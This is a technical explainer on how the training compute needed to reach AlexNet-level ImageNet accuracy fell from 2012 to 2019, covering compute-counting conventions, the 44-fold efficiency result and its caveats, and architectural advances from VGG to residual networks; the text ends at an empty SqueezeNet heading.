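# Algorithmic efficiency gains in image classification since AlexNet

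## ImageNet, AlexNet and how training compute is counted

Image classification is the task of assigning a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "strawberry" or "container ship". Since 2012 the usual tool has been a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A computer tunes these numbers on labelled example images, a process called training. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, but researchers have kept finding ways to reach the same accuracy with fewer. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the operations needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that they halved about every nine months. Both figures rely on a single benchmark, ImageNet,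 and use AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the baseline. They also depend on a convention for counting operations that is less settled than it looks.

### The benchmark and its contest

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng et al., *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Work on training efficiency mostly uses a fixed subset, ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per category) and 50,000 validation images (50 per category). Researchers keep the validation images out of training and use them to check the finished network. The organisers of a yearly contest that began in 2010 judged entries on a further 100,000 test images, whose labels they withheld.

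The organisers found candidate pictures by querying image search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each picture showed the intended category. The organisers later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors. Some categories are hard to tell apart, such as the 120 dog breeds that have been on the list since 2012.

Each image has only one label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and an algorithm cannot determine which of the two the annotators meant. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images that pass this test, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the first guess matches. Top-5 error and top-1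 error are the shares that fail each test. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both measures ranked the entries in the same order in the early contests, so the organisers used only top-5 from 2012. The two measures are not interchangeable in efficiency research, where Hernandez and Brown fixed a top-5 accuracy and Erdil and Besiroglu modelled top-1 accuracy.

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet classification contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, then dropped to 16.4% in 2012. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists later winning errors of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. By then the contest had little left to measure, and the organisers retired it.

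### AlexNet

Three researchers at the University of Toronto produced the 2012 drop in error. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, almost ten points higher than Toronto's and close to that of the previous year's winner (on a slightly different list of categories). The Tokyo team and the other leading entrants computed hand-designed summaries of each image and fed them to a simple classifier, whereas the Toronto team trained a network on the raw pixel values.

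*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights and about 650,000 artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. Training took about a week on two Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), and their memory limited the network's size.

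At test time, the team averaged the network's predictions over ten versions of each image (five overlapping patches and their mirror images). This tends to raise accuracy without adding training compute. Published accuracies for AlexNet differ partly because not every evaluation uses such averaging. Hernandez and Brown, for instance, scored their retrained copy on a single central patch of each image.

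### What happens in a training run

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, with three values (red, green and blue) for each pixel. A convolution slides a small filter over this grid. The filter is a block of weights, often three positions wide and three high. At each stop, the computer multiplies every weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products to get one number in an output grid. A layer has many filters, each with its own output grid, or channel, and the next layer takes all of those channels as input.

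The cost is easy to work out. Wu (2019), in *Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, writes the convolution as a set of nested loops, and the number of steps in the innermost loop is

multiply-adds = F² × K² × M × N

for a square grid F positions wide, filters K positions wide, M input channels and N output channels. Take a layer near the start of a network, with a 112 × 112 grid, 3 × 3 filters and 32 channels in and out. It needs about 116 million multiply-adds and has 9,216 weights. A layer near the end, with a 7 × 7 grid and 512 channels in and out, needs exactly as many multiply-adds but has 2.36 million weights, 256 times more. So the number of parameters is a poor guide to compute in a convolutional network, since the same few weights do their work again at every position. The formula also shows why image size matters so much: halving the width and height of the grid cuts the cost of the layer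 to a quarter. Moving the filter two positions at a time has about the same effect.

A forward pass runs an image through all the layers, turning its pixels into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. During training, the computer then compares those probabilities with the correct label and measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The computer then adjusts each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

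The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. A rate that is too high makes the weights overshoot, so training may never settle, while one that is too low slows progress. Most training recipes start with a high rate and reduce it later. Training processes images in batches and updates the weights once per batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Hernandez and Brown used batches of 256 images, which makes an epoch on ImageNet-1k about 5,000 updates, and trained their version of AlexNet for 90 epochs.

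### The counting rule

Few papers report how many operations a training run took, so researchers reconstruct the number from the design of the network. OpenAI did this for its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out the rule in general form:

training compute = 3 × operations per image in a forward pass × images per epoch × epochs

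The factor of 3 accounts for one forward pass plus a backward pass that takes twice as much compute, because each layer must calculate gradients for both its weights and its inputs. The layer before it needs the input gradients to calculate its own.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* works through the arithmetic for the simplest case, a layer that multiplies an N × P matrix of inputs by a P × M matrix of weights. Each of the N × M outputs is a sum of P products, so the forward pass takes NPM multiplications and about as many additions, or 2NPM operations. The weight gradient is the product of the transposed inputs and the gradient from the layer above, which takes another 2NPM. The input gradient is the product of the gradient from the layer above and the transposed weights, which also takes 2NPM. The total is 6NPM, three times the forward pass. A convolution does the same kind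 of arithmetic with shared weights, so the ratio also applies there.

The 2:1 ratio of backward to forward operations is still an approximation. The first layer can skip the input gradient because no layer comes before it, so its backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass. Updating the weights also takes some operations, though these are negligible with large batches. Epoch AI puts the ratio between 1:1 and 3:1 depending on the setting, and close to 2:1 for deep convolutional networks with large batches. Measurements on running networks also pointed to 2:1 after Epoch AI corrected errors in the operation-counting software.

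AlexNet is a reasonable test of the rule. It has 630 million connections, and each requires one multiplication and one addition per image, so a forward pass takes about 1.26 billion operations. Multiplying by 3, by 1,281,167 images and by 90 epochs gives roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Erdil and Besiroglu use 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for the same network, a close match for estimates of this kind.

### FLOPs and multiply-adds

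In the worked example, a multiplication and an addition counted as two operations. Much of the vision literature counts the pair as one operation and uses "FLOPs" for both units.

Strictly, a FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, so a multiply-add is two FLOPs. But a neural network's computation consists almost entirely of multiply-adds, and many chips carry out each one as a single instruction, so it is natural to count the pair as one. Wu acknowledges that a multiply-add contains two operations but follows convention and uses "FLOP" and "multiply-add" interchangeably. Chip makers usually count two when they advertise speed, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, does the same to match them. OpenAI's 2018 analysis also counted additions and multiplications separately, in a passage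 that AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes, and treated all operations alike regardless of numerical precision.

Hernandez and Brown's appendix lists AlexNet at 0.77 "gigaflops" per image, which is almost certainly a count of multiply-adds, given the original network's 630 million connections. The figure in FLOPs would be about 1.5 billion. The column heading for the totals gives the unit as teraflop/s-days (a trillion operations per second for a day), but AlexNet's entry of 266.1 would then mean 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, around fifty times the estimate above. The entries make sense only if they are in units of 10¹⁵ operations and include the factor of 3, which the formula below the table omits.

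None of this affects comparisons between networks whose compute is counted the same way. If every entry in a table is too small by a factor of two, or in the wrong unit, the error cancels when one entry is divided by another, and so does the factor of 3. But if one network's count comes from a paper that uses FLOPs and another's from a paper that uses multiply-adds, the ratio is wrong by a factor of two.

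### Efficiency gains and halving times

In classical computer science, a better algorithm solves the same problem in fewer steps. Some methods take on the order of n² steps to sort a list of n items, while better ones take on the order of n log n. Neural networks give only approximate answers, so there is no exact solution at which to stop counting steps. Hernandez and Brown instead choose an accuracy target and measure how much training compute each network needs to reach it. Their main target is 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which their retrained AlexNet reached. The algorithmic efficiency gain is the older network's compute divided by the newer one's, so halving the operations needed to reach the target is a twofold gain.

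Fixing the accuracy keeps the effect of larger budgets out of the measure. A laboratory that spends ten times as much on training may well get a more accurate network, but that alone does not reduce the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. Counting operations rather than hours or dollars excludes the effect of faster chips, since a new GPU performs the same operations sooner. The measure also excludes the compute used for inference, which is running a network after training. Inference needs only forward passes, so a network can take little compute to run and still take a lot to train if it needs many epochs. The count covers only the final training run. Leaving out earlier trials understates the compute behind designs that come from a large automated search, and it understates the benefit of methods that make training easier to get right the first time.

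The drawback of this separation is that operation counts can diverge from the time a training run takes. Chips spend much of their time and energy moving numbers to and from memory. Wu compares an ordinary convolution with a depthwise one, in which each filter covers a single channel, for the 112 × 112 layer described earlier. The depthwise version needs 32 times fewer multiply-adds. But it reads and writes nearly as many numbers, because the input and output grids are as large as before, so on many chips the speedup will be far less than 32-fold.

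To compare gains over different periods, researchers convert them into a halving time:

halving time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(gain)

The logarithm is the number of halvings in the gain. Suppose one network needs 800 units of compute to reach a given accuracy, and another, published 36 months later, needs 100. The gain is 8, or three halvings, so the halving time is 12 months. If the price of an operation also fell to a quarter over the same period, the cost of training would fall 32-fold, but only the factor of 8 would be algorithmic. Counting the first network's compute in FLOPs and the second's in multiply-adds would make the gain appear to be 16 and the halving time 9 months, purely because the units differ.

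## Retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy: the 44-fold result

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, published their measurement in May 2020. They trained 15 well-known image classifiers under nearly the same conditions and recorded how many epochs each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They took the figures for a sixteenth network, Google's EfficientNet-b0, from its designers. AlexNet needed 44 times as much training compute to reach that accuracy as EfficientNet-b0, which appeared seven years later.

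### The experiment

Papers usually report a network's accuracy at the end of training. Hernandez and Brown wanted to know how early in training each network reached AlexNet's much lower accuracy, so they had to train the networks themselves. They took most of their code from the example models included with PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and added public implementations of MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two designs meant for phones.

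Each network trained for 90 epochs in batches of 256 images, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-by-batch weight updates described earlier. Training also used momentum of 0.9, which keeps the weights moving in the direction of earlier steps, and weight decay of 0.0001, which pulls each weight slightly towards zero. VGG-11 and GoogLeNet started with a learning rate of 0.01 because their designs predate batch normalisation, a technique that makes larger steps safe. The default for newer designs was 0.1.

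AlexNet kept the schedule from its original paper, which cuts the learning rate to a tenth every 30 epochs. For the other networks, Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly, by a factor of 1,000 over the whole run. They checked these default settings only on ResNet-18, trying starting rates of about three times and a third of the default, and total reductions of 250-fold and 2,500-fold. The defaults did best, and Hernandez and Brown did little other tuning.

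The 79.1% target was AlexNet's final accuracy, so AlexNet needs all 90 epochs by definition. For every other network, training is counted only up to the first epoch at which it reaches at least 79.1%.

### The compute table

The table lists all 16 networks in order of the compute they needed. The counts treat a multiply-add as one operation.

| Network | Epochs to reach target | Operations per image (billions) | Training compute (10¹⁵ operations) | Gain over AlexNet |
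|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 367.7 | 0.72 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 7 | 11.46 | 308.0 | 0.86 |
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 118.6 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 9 | 3.43 | 118.5 | 2.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 7 | 4.29 | 115.3 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 1.70 | 97.9 | 2.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 2.70 | 82.9 | 3.2 |
| SqueezeNet v1.1 | 53 | 0.36 | 73.1 | 3.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3 |
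| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11 |
| MobileNet v2 | 16 | 0.33 | 20.2 | 13 |
| ShuffleNet v2 1.5x | 13 | 0.31 | 15.4 | 17 |
| ShuffleNet v1 1x | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 1x | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

The headline figure comes from two of these rows. With the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes, the sums are

AlexNet: 90 × 0.77 × 10⁹ × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 3 = 2.66 × 10¹⁷

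EfficientNet-b0: 4 × 0.39 × 10⁹ × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 3 = 6.0 × 10¹⁵

and the first divided by the second is 44.

The project's public repository, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, confirms that the appendix's compute column is in units of 10¹⁵ operations, despite its label. It lists AlexNet at 3.1 teraflop/s-days and EfficientNet-b0 at 0.069. A teraflop/s-day is 10¹² operations per second for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ operations, so these are 2.7 × 10¹⁷ and 6.0 × 10¹⁵ operations, which match the sums above.

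The counts of operations per image for AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 come from different sources but use the same unit, the multiply-add, so they can be compared directly. Hernandez and Brown used a software tool to count AlexNet's 0.77 billion operations, and took EfficientNet-b0's 0.39 billion from the paper that introduced it, Tan and Le's *EfficientNet* (2019). A later survey, *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021), counted two operations per multiply-add and put AlexNet at 1.42 billion and EfficientNet-B1, the next size up from b0, at 1.40 billion. Tan and Le's figure for B1 is 0.70 billion, exactly half the survey's, and Hernandez and Brown's figure for AlexNet is roughly half.

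In FLOPs, both totals would double, and AlexNet's would be 5.3 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, estimated a similar figure from the hardware. Two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations per second, would perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in five and a half days at an assumed 33% of that peak.

The table also shows that a newer network does not necessarily need less compute to reach a given accuracy. VGG-11 reached the target in 12 epochs, and its final accuracy was well above AlexNet's, but it needed ten times as many operations per image and so used more compute overall. Hernandez and Brown plotted accuracy against compute during training and found that VGG-11 used more compute than AlexNet to reach every level of accuracy, while GoogLeNet used less. ResNet-50 came after GoogLeNet and is more accurate when fully trained, but it took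 almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

Only six of the 16 networks ever held the record: AlexNet, GoogLeNet (September 2014), MobileNet v1 (April 2017), ShuffleNet v1 (July 2017), ShuffleNet v2 (June 2018) and EfficientNet-b0 (May 2019). No network in the set beat GoogLeNet for 31 months, and then two set new records within three months. Hernandez and Brown write that most researchers found the gains surprisingly high and regular. The gains are regular over the full seven years, but the individual steps are uneven and depend on which networks were in the sample.

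### The 16-month halving time

The repository dates AlexNet to 1 June 2012 and EfficientNet-b0 to 28 May 2019, which are 83.9 months apart. A 44-fold gain is 5.46 halvings, so the halving time between the endpoints is 15.4 months, slightly less than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown state. They do not explain how they got 16, but a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six record gains gives 15.8 months, which would account for it. One table in their paper gives the period as six years, which would imply a halving time of about 13 months, but the publication dates are about seven years apart.

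The 44-fold gain depends more on EfficientNet-b0 than the halving time does. Without that network, the series ends with ShuffleNet v2 in June 2018, with a 25-fold gain and a halving time of 15.7 months. Hernandez and Brown also made a rougher estimate of the halving time for a higher target, ResNet-50's accuracy, and got 17 months.

Hernandez and Brown compared the 44-fold gain with Moore's law, which they took to mean that the price of an operation halves every two years. Over the same seven years, that would cut the price 11-fold. The two effects multiply, so the cost of training a network to AlexNet's accuracy would have fallen almost 500-fold, with algorithms responsible for the larger share.

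Hernandez and Brown also estimated, more speculatively, that the "effective compute" available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute used by the largest training runs by the 25-fold efficiency gain at AlexNet's accuracy over the same period. This assumes that savings on a small image classifier carry over to the largest systems of 2018, which included game-playing programs and language models. Their evidence for this is thin, but it suggests that savings were larger elsewhere. In machine translation, for example, the Transformer, a 2017 design, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

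### How the result depends on the set-up

Smoothing the learning rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. With the usual stepped schedule, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly 31 epochs, just after the first cut in the rate. At a high rate the weights keep overshooting, and accuracy jumps once the steps get smaller. Lowering the rate gradually produces some of that improvement earlier. ResNet-50 reached the target in 8 epochs, and would have needed almost four times as much compute if it had taken 31. If the two 1x ShuffleNets had also taken 31 epochs, their efficiency gains would have been 16-fold instead of 21-fold and 25-fold.

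Smoothing the schedule made no meaningful difference to final accuracy, but it could change a network's measured efficiency by more than the step from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0 did.

The 44-fold gain also depends partly on how long AlexNet's team kept training after the network had almost stopped improving. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs, but it had reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62, soon after the second cut in its learning rate, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if the team had stopped at epoch 62, the overall gain would have been 30-fold. The halving time would then be about 17 months. They saw no way to correct for the extra epochs without making the measurement much more complicated.

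The 44-fold result depends heavily on EfficientNet-b0's count of 4 epochs. Mingxing Tan, one of the network's designers, read points off its learning curves for Hernandez and Brown and ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate climbs from a low value. He cut the warm-up from his usual 5 epochs to 1. With the usual setting, the rate would still have been climbing when the network passed the target. The record run was therefore partly adjusted for fast early progress, and its conditions differed from those of the other 15. Whole epochs are also a coarse unit when the count is this small. A count of 5 would have made the gain 36-fold, and a count of 3 would have made it 59-fold.

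Several of the retrained networks fell short of their published accuracy. GoogLeNet reached 88.0% top-5 against 89.9% in its paper, ShuffleNet v1 64.6% top-1 against 67.6%, and MobileNet v2 68.5% top-1 against 72.0%. MobileNet v1 and SqueezeNet did slightly better than their papers. The gaps are larger for VGG-11 (86.8% top-5 against 93.0%) and AlexNet (79.0% when retrained, 79.1% in PyTorch's run, 83.0% in its paper), but part of the difference comes from how accuracy was evaluated. For example, the published VGG figure was not based on a single central patch of each image.

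A faithful copy of GoogLeNet or ShuffleNet might have reached the target sooner, which would make their gains larger. AlexNet's shortfall also lowers the accuracy target for every other network. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the choice of target changes estimates of this type by around a factor of ten.

### Why the gain may be larger than 44

Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress, mainly because the series begins with AlexNet and so leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself. Matching its accuracy with the methods of 2011 would have taken far more compute, but nobody has measured how much. As an example, they say that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They suggest that new capabilities might represent efficiency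 gains of 100-fold or more. This is a good reason not to treat the 44-fold gain as all the progress in image classification since before 2012. It does not change the estimate for 2012 to 2019, which compares networks that had all reached AlexNet's accuracy.

Their second reason is that the AlexNet team optimised its network for the accuracy it reached, whereas the designers of later networks tuned for higher accuracy at the end of training. Tuning the later networks to reach 79.1% quickly could only increase their gains, and the effect of smoothing the learning rate suggests that substantial further gains were possible. But AlexNet kept its 2012 schedule, so nobody knows how much compute a better one would have saved, and the 62-epoch result suggests that it would have saved some.

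As far as Hernandez and Brown could tell, the retrained AlexNet also used a better method for setting its starting weights than the original did. That would make the baseline stronger than it was in 2012 and the measured gain smaller.

They also point out that the count ignores savings from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of GPUs, neither of which reduces the number of operations. Erdil and Besiroglu object that an old network retrained on new software may benefit from years of improvements in libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN, which carries out convolutions on GPUs. They therefore excluded re-implementations from their own data. The objection would be serious for a comparison of training times, but it is weaker for a count of operations because a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time.

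### Search and tuning costs

Excluding earlier trials from the count matters most for EfficientNet-b0, because Tan and Le found its design through neural architecture search, an automated procedure that tests candidate designs. Their search scored each candidate on its accuracy and its number of operations per image. The 6.0 × 10¹⁵ operations in the table do not include this search.

Such searches can take a great deal of compute. OpenAI's 2018 analysis put the compute for an earlier search, which trained 12,800 networks, at about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, some 4,000 times its figure for AlexNet. Tan and Le's search was a different one, so this only indicates how much compute the omission can hide. A search needs to happen only once, after which anyone can train the resulting network. Leaving it out is therefore reasonable when measuring the compute needed to train a classifier with known methods,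 but misleading when measuring the compute the field spent developing those methods.

Hernandez and Brown did not try to put a number on these costs, or on the failed runs that easier-to-train designs save.

### Inference

Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at the compute needed to run a trained network. They report that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times less inference compute five years later, with the compute required halving every 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times less after three and a half years, halving every 13 months. They conclude that training and inference efficiency may improve at similar rates, but note that they had far fewer data points for inference.

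The 18-fold figure matches one in *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) for a half-width model that needs 38 million multiply-adds per image. The full-width model in the training table needs 140 million, only 5.5 times fewer than AlexNet. The 18-fold speedup is also theoretical, based on counting operations. Zhang and colleagues measured a speedup of about 13-fold on an ARM-based mobile processor.

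Desislavov and colleagues tracked inference compute up to 2021. In one comparison, they held compute roughly constant, at about 1.4 billion FLOPs per image, and found that top-1 accuracy rose from 56.5% for AlexNet in 2012 to 79.1% for EfficientNet-B1 in 2019. (This figure matches the 79.1% top-5 target by coincidence.) The compute needed to run the most accurate networks did not fall. The best one in the survey, from 2021, reached 90.2% top-1 accuracy and needed 1,040 billion FLOPs per image, over 700 times as many as AlexNet. Desislavov and colleagues also found that a network with similar accuracy that needed much less compute usually appeared within a couple of years of each new record.

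### The public tracker and the end of the series

When OpenAI announced the 44-fold result, it also promised to track efficiency records publicly. It said it probably did not know of some records and invited researchers to submit them. OpenAI set four targets in its repository, two for image classification and two for translation. Entrants had to supply their calculations, and for the image targets they could train only on ImageNet. They could automatically generate altered copies of its images but could not add human-written captions.

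OpenAI's tracker, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), dates from 13 April 2020 and last changed on 1 June, seven weeks later. Its most recent entry for AlexNet-level accuracy is EfficientNet-b0, which was already in the original paper.

No one else appears to have extended the AlexNet-level series since. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of language models, still cites the 44-fold gain from 2012 to 2019 for computer vision. Its experiments also showed that measured rates of progress depend on the reference algorithm, which for the image series is PyTorch's implementation of AlexNet.

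AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, is still producing results, but its scope is narrower. Under the rules in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), entrants can change the update rule, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and how training examples go into batches, but the networks and the hardware (four Nvidia A100 GPUs) stay fixed. AlgoPerf can therefore measure the saving from a better learning-rate schedule, but not from replacing AlexNet with EfficientNet-b0.

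## Network designs that cut the compute, from VGG to EfficientNet

Hernandez and Brown kept the training settings nearly constant, so most of the differences in their compute table come from the networks' designs. VGG was designed for higher accuracy, GoogLeNet for the best accuracy within a fixed number of operations, and MobileNet and ShuffleNet to run on phones. None of the networks in the table was designed to reach AlexNet's accuracy with as little training compute as possible, so the savings in training compute were largely a by-product.

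### VGG: small filters in deep stacks

AlexNet's first layer uses 11 × 11 filters and moves them four pixels at a time. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used 3 × 3 filters throughout, moved them one pixel at a time and used many more layers. Their networks are known as VGG, after their research group at Oxford.

Two stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters cover the same patch of the input as one layer of 5 × 5 filters, and three cover a 7 × 7 patch. With C channels in and out, three 3 × 3 layers have 3 × 3² × C² = 27C² weights, while a single 7 × 7 layer has 49C². Each weight requires one multiply-add at every grid position, so the stack also needs 45% fewer operations. The stack sets negative values to zero three times instead of once, which lets it represent more complicated functions.

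To test the idea, Simonyan and Zisserman took a 13-layer network and replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers with one 5 × 5 layer. The shallower network's top-1 error was 7% higher. They also found that going from 11 layers to 16 cut top-1 error from 29.6% to 27.0%, but a 19-layer version did no better, at 27.3%.

Small filters therefore need fewer multiply-adds than large ones that cover the same area, but VGG's extra layers and large grids added far more than the small filters saved. The second convolutional layer of VGG-11, the smallest version, has a 112 × 112 grid, 64 input channels and 128 output channels. It needs 112² × 3² × 64 × 128 = 0.92 billion multiply-adds, more than AlexNet's whole forward pass (0.77 billion). A forward pass of VGG-19 needs 19.6 billion. Training one of the VGG networks took two to three weeks on four GPUs.

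Bad starting weights could also stall training in the deeper versions, so Simonyan and Zisserman first trained the 11-layer network and copied some of its layers into the deeper ones. They later found that a better way of drawing random starting weights made this unnecessary.

### GoogLeNet: fewer channels before the expensive step

GoogLeNet beat VGG in the 2014 contest with far fewer operations. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed most of the experimental networks in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* to use at most 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image, so that they would be practical to run.

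GoogLeNet's building block, the Inception module, applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters to the same input in parallel, along with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small patch. It then joins the outputs into one set of channels. The 5 × 5 filters require a lot of computation when the input has many channels, so Szegedy and colleagues put a 1 × 1 convolution in front of them. Each 1 × 1 filter computes a weighted sum of the channels at a single position, so a layer with fewer of these filters than input channels compresses the input.

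The first module in GoogLeNet shows how much this saves. Its input is a 28 × 28 grid with 192 channels, and its 5 × 5 filters produce 32 channels. Applied directly, they would need

28² × 5² × 192 × 32 = 120 million multiply-adds.

GoogLeNet first reduces the 192 channels to 16, and the two steps together need

28² × 192 × 16 + 28² × 5² × 16 × 32 = 12.4 million multiply-adds,

almost ten times fewer. The whole module needs 128 million, so without the reduction this one branch would have cost nearly as much as everything in it. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) attributes much of GoogLeNet's gain to its generous use of such reductions. They lose little because the outputs at neighbouring positions are highly correlated.

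GoogLeNet also changed the end of the network. In VGG, a fully connected layer links every value in the last 7 × 7 grid of 512 channels to 4,096 neurons, which takes 103 million of VGG-11's 133 million weights. GoogLeNet averages each channel over its grid and passes the 1,024 averages to a single layer with about a million weights. Szegedy and colleagues found that averaging raised top-1 accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. Averaging saves much more memory than compute, since each fully connected weight is used in only one multiply-add per image, and those 103 million weights account for about 1% of VGG-11's operations.

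The retrained GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet. Its 4.3-fold gain came entirely from reaching the target in 8 epochs instead of 90. The 1 × 1 reductions helped by keeping the compute for a 22-layer network manageable.

### Batch normalisation

Each layer's input depends on the weights of all earlier layers, so a small change near the start of a deep network can grow into a large one in later layers. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) argued in *Batch Normalization* that this forces later layers to keep adapting to shifting inputs and makes small learning rates necessary. To counter this, they rescale the values inside the network at every training step.

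For each channel, the computer collects the values at all grid positions for all images in the batch, and calculates their mean and variance. It then replaces each value x with

y = γ × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other weights, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, and the prediction for one image no longer depends on the others in its batch.

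If all the weights feeding a normalised layer double, its output stays the same because normalisation divides out the change, and the gradient for those weights halves. Large weights therefore change more slowly, which keeps training stable at higher learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy left normalisation's precise effect on gradients for later study.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on a variant of GoogLeNet called Inception. They counted the training steps it took to reach 72.2% top-1 accuracy, the best that the network achieved without batch normalization.

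| Version | Initial learning rate | Steps to 72.2% (millions) | Best top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation only | 0.0015 | 13.3 | 72.7% |
| With normalisation and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 | 73.0% |
| Same, with a higher rate | 0.045 | 2.7 | 74.8% |

The often-quoted 14-fold saving comes from comparing 31.0 million training steps with 2.1 million. Hernandez and Brown cite it as a saving in operations, which is reasonable because normalisation adds little arithmetic to each step. But normalisation alone gave a 2.3-fold saving. The remaining factor of about six came from several other changes made together. Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate fivefold and made it decay six times faster. They also removed dropout (randomly switching off neurons to prevent memorisation), weakened the weight decay, shuffled the images more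 thoroughly and distorted them less.

Some of these changes were possible only because of normalisation. When Ioffe and Szegedy tried the fivefold higher learning rate on the original Inception, its weights grew until they overflowed. Part of the gain from the other changes is therefore due to normalisation, although the experiment doesn't measure how much. The baseline was also slow to train. With batches of 32 images, its 31 million steps come to about 770 epochs, roughly ten times VGG's 74, and the saving might have been smaller against a better-tuned baseline.

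### Residual connections

Normalisation let much deeper networks begin to learn, but adding layers could still make them worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one. In principle the deeper network should do at least as well, since its extra layers could copy their input. It also did worse on the training images, which rules out memorisation as the cause, and training for three times as long did not help.

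He and colleagues added shortcuts that carry the input of every two layers around them and add it to their output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the two layers compute. If the best output is the input itself, training only has to push the layers' weights towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input through two layers of filters.

Going from 18 to 34 layers raised top-1 error from 27.94% to 28.54% without shortcuts, but lowered it from 27.88% to 25.03% with them. The two 34-layer networks have the same number of weights and need the same 3.6 billion multiply-adds, so the shortcuts cut error by 3.5 points with almost no extra computation per image. The two 18-layer networks were about equally accurate after training, but the one with shortcuts learned faster early on, which matters more than final accuracy when the target is as low as AlexNet's accuracy.

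For still deeper networks, He and colleagues borrowed the 1 × 1 reduction. In ResNet-50, a block that receives 256 channels reduces them to 64, applies 3 × 3 filters and expands the result back to 256. On a 56 × 56 grid this takes 218 million multiply-adds, compared with 231 million for a block of two ordinary 3 × 3 layers with only 64 channels. The design works well only if the shortcut is a plain copy, because a layer of weights on it would double the block's compute. Even the 152-layer version needs 11.3 billion multiply-adds, fewer than the 15.3 billion for VGG-16.

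ResNet-50 cut the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by only a factor of 2.2, in large part because it is larger than that target requires.

### SqueezeNet: fewer weights, not fewer operations

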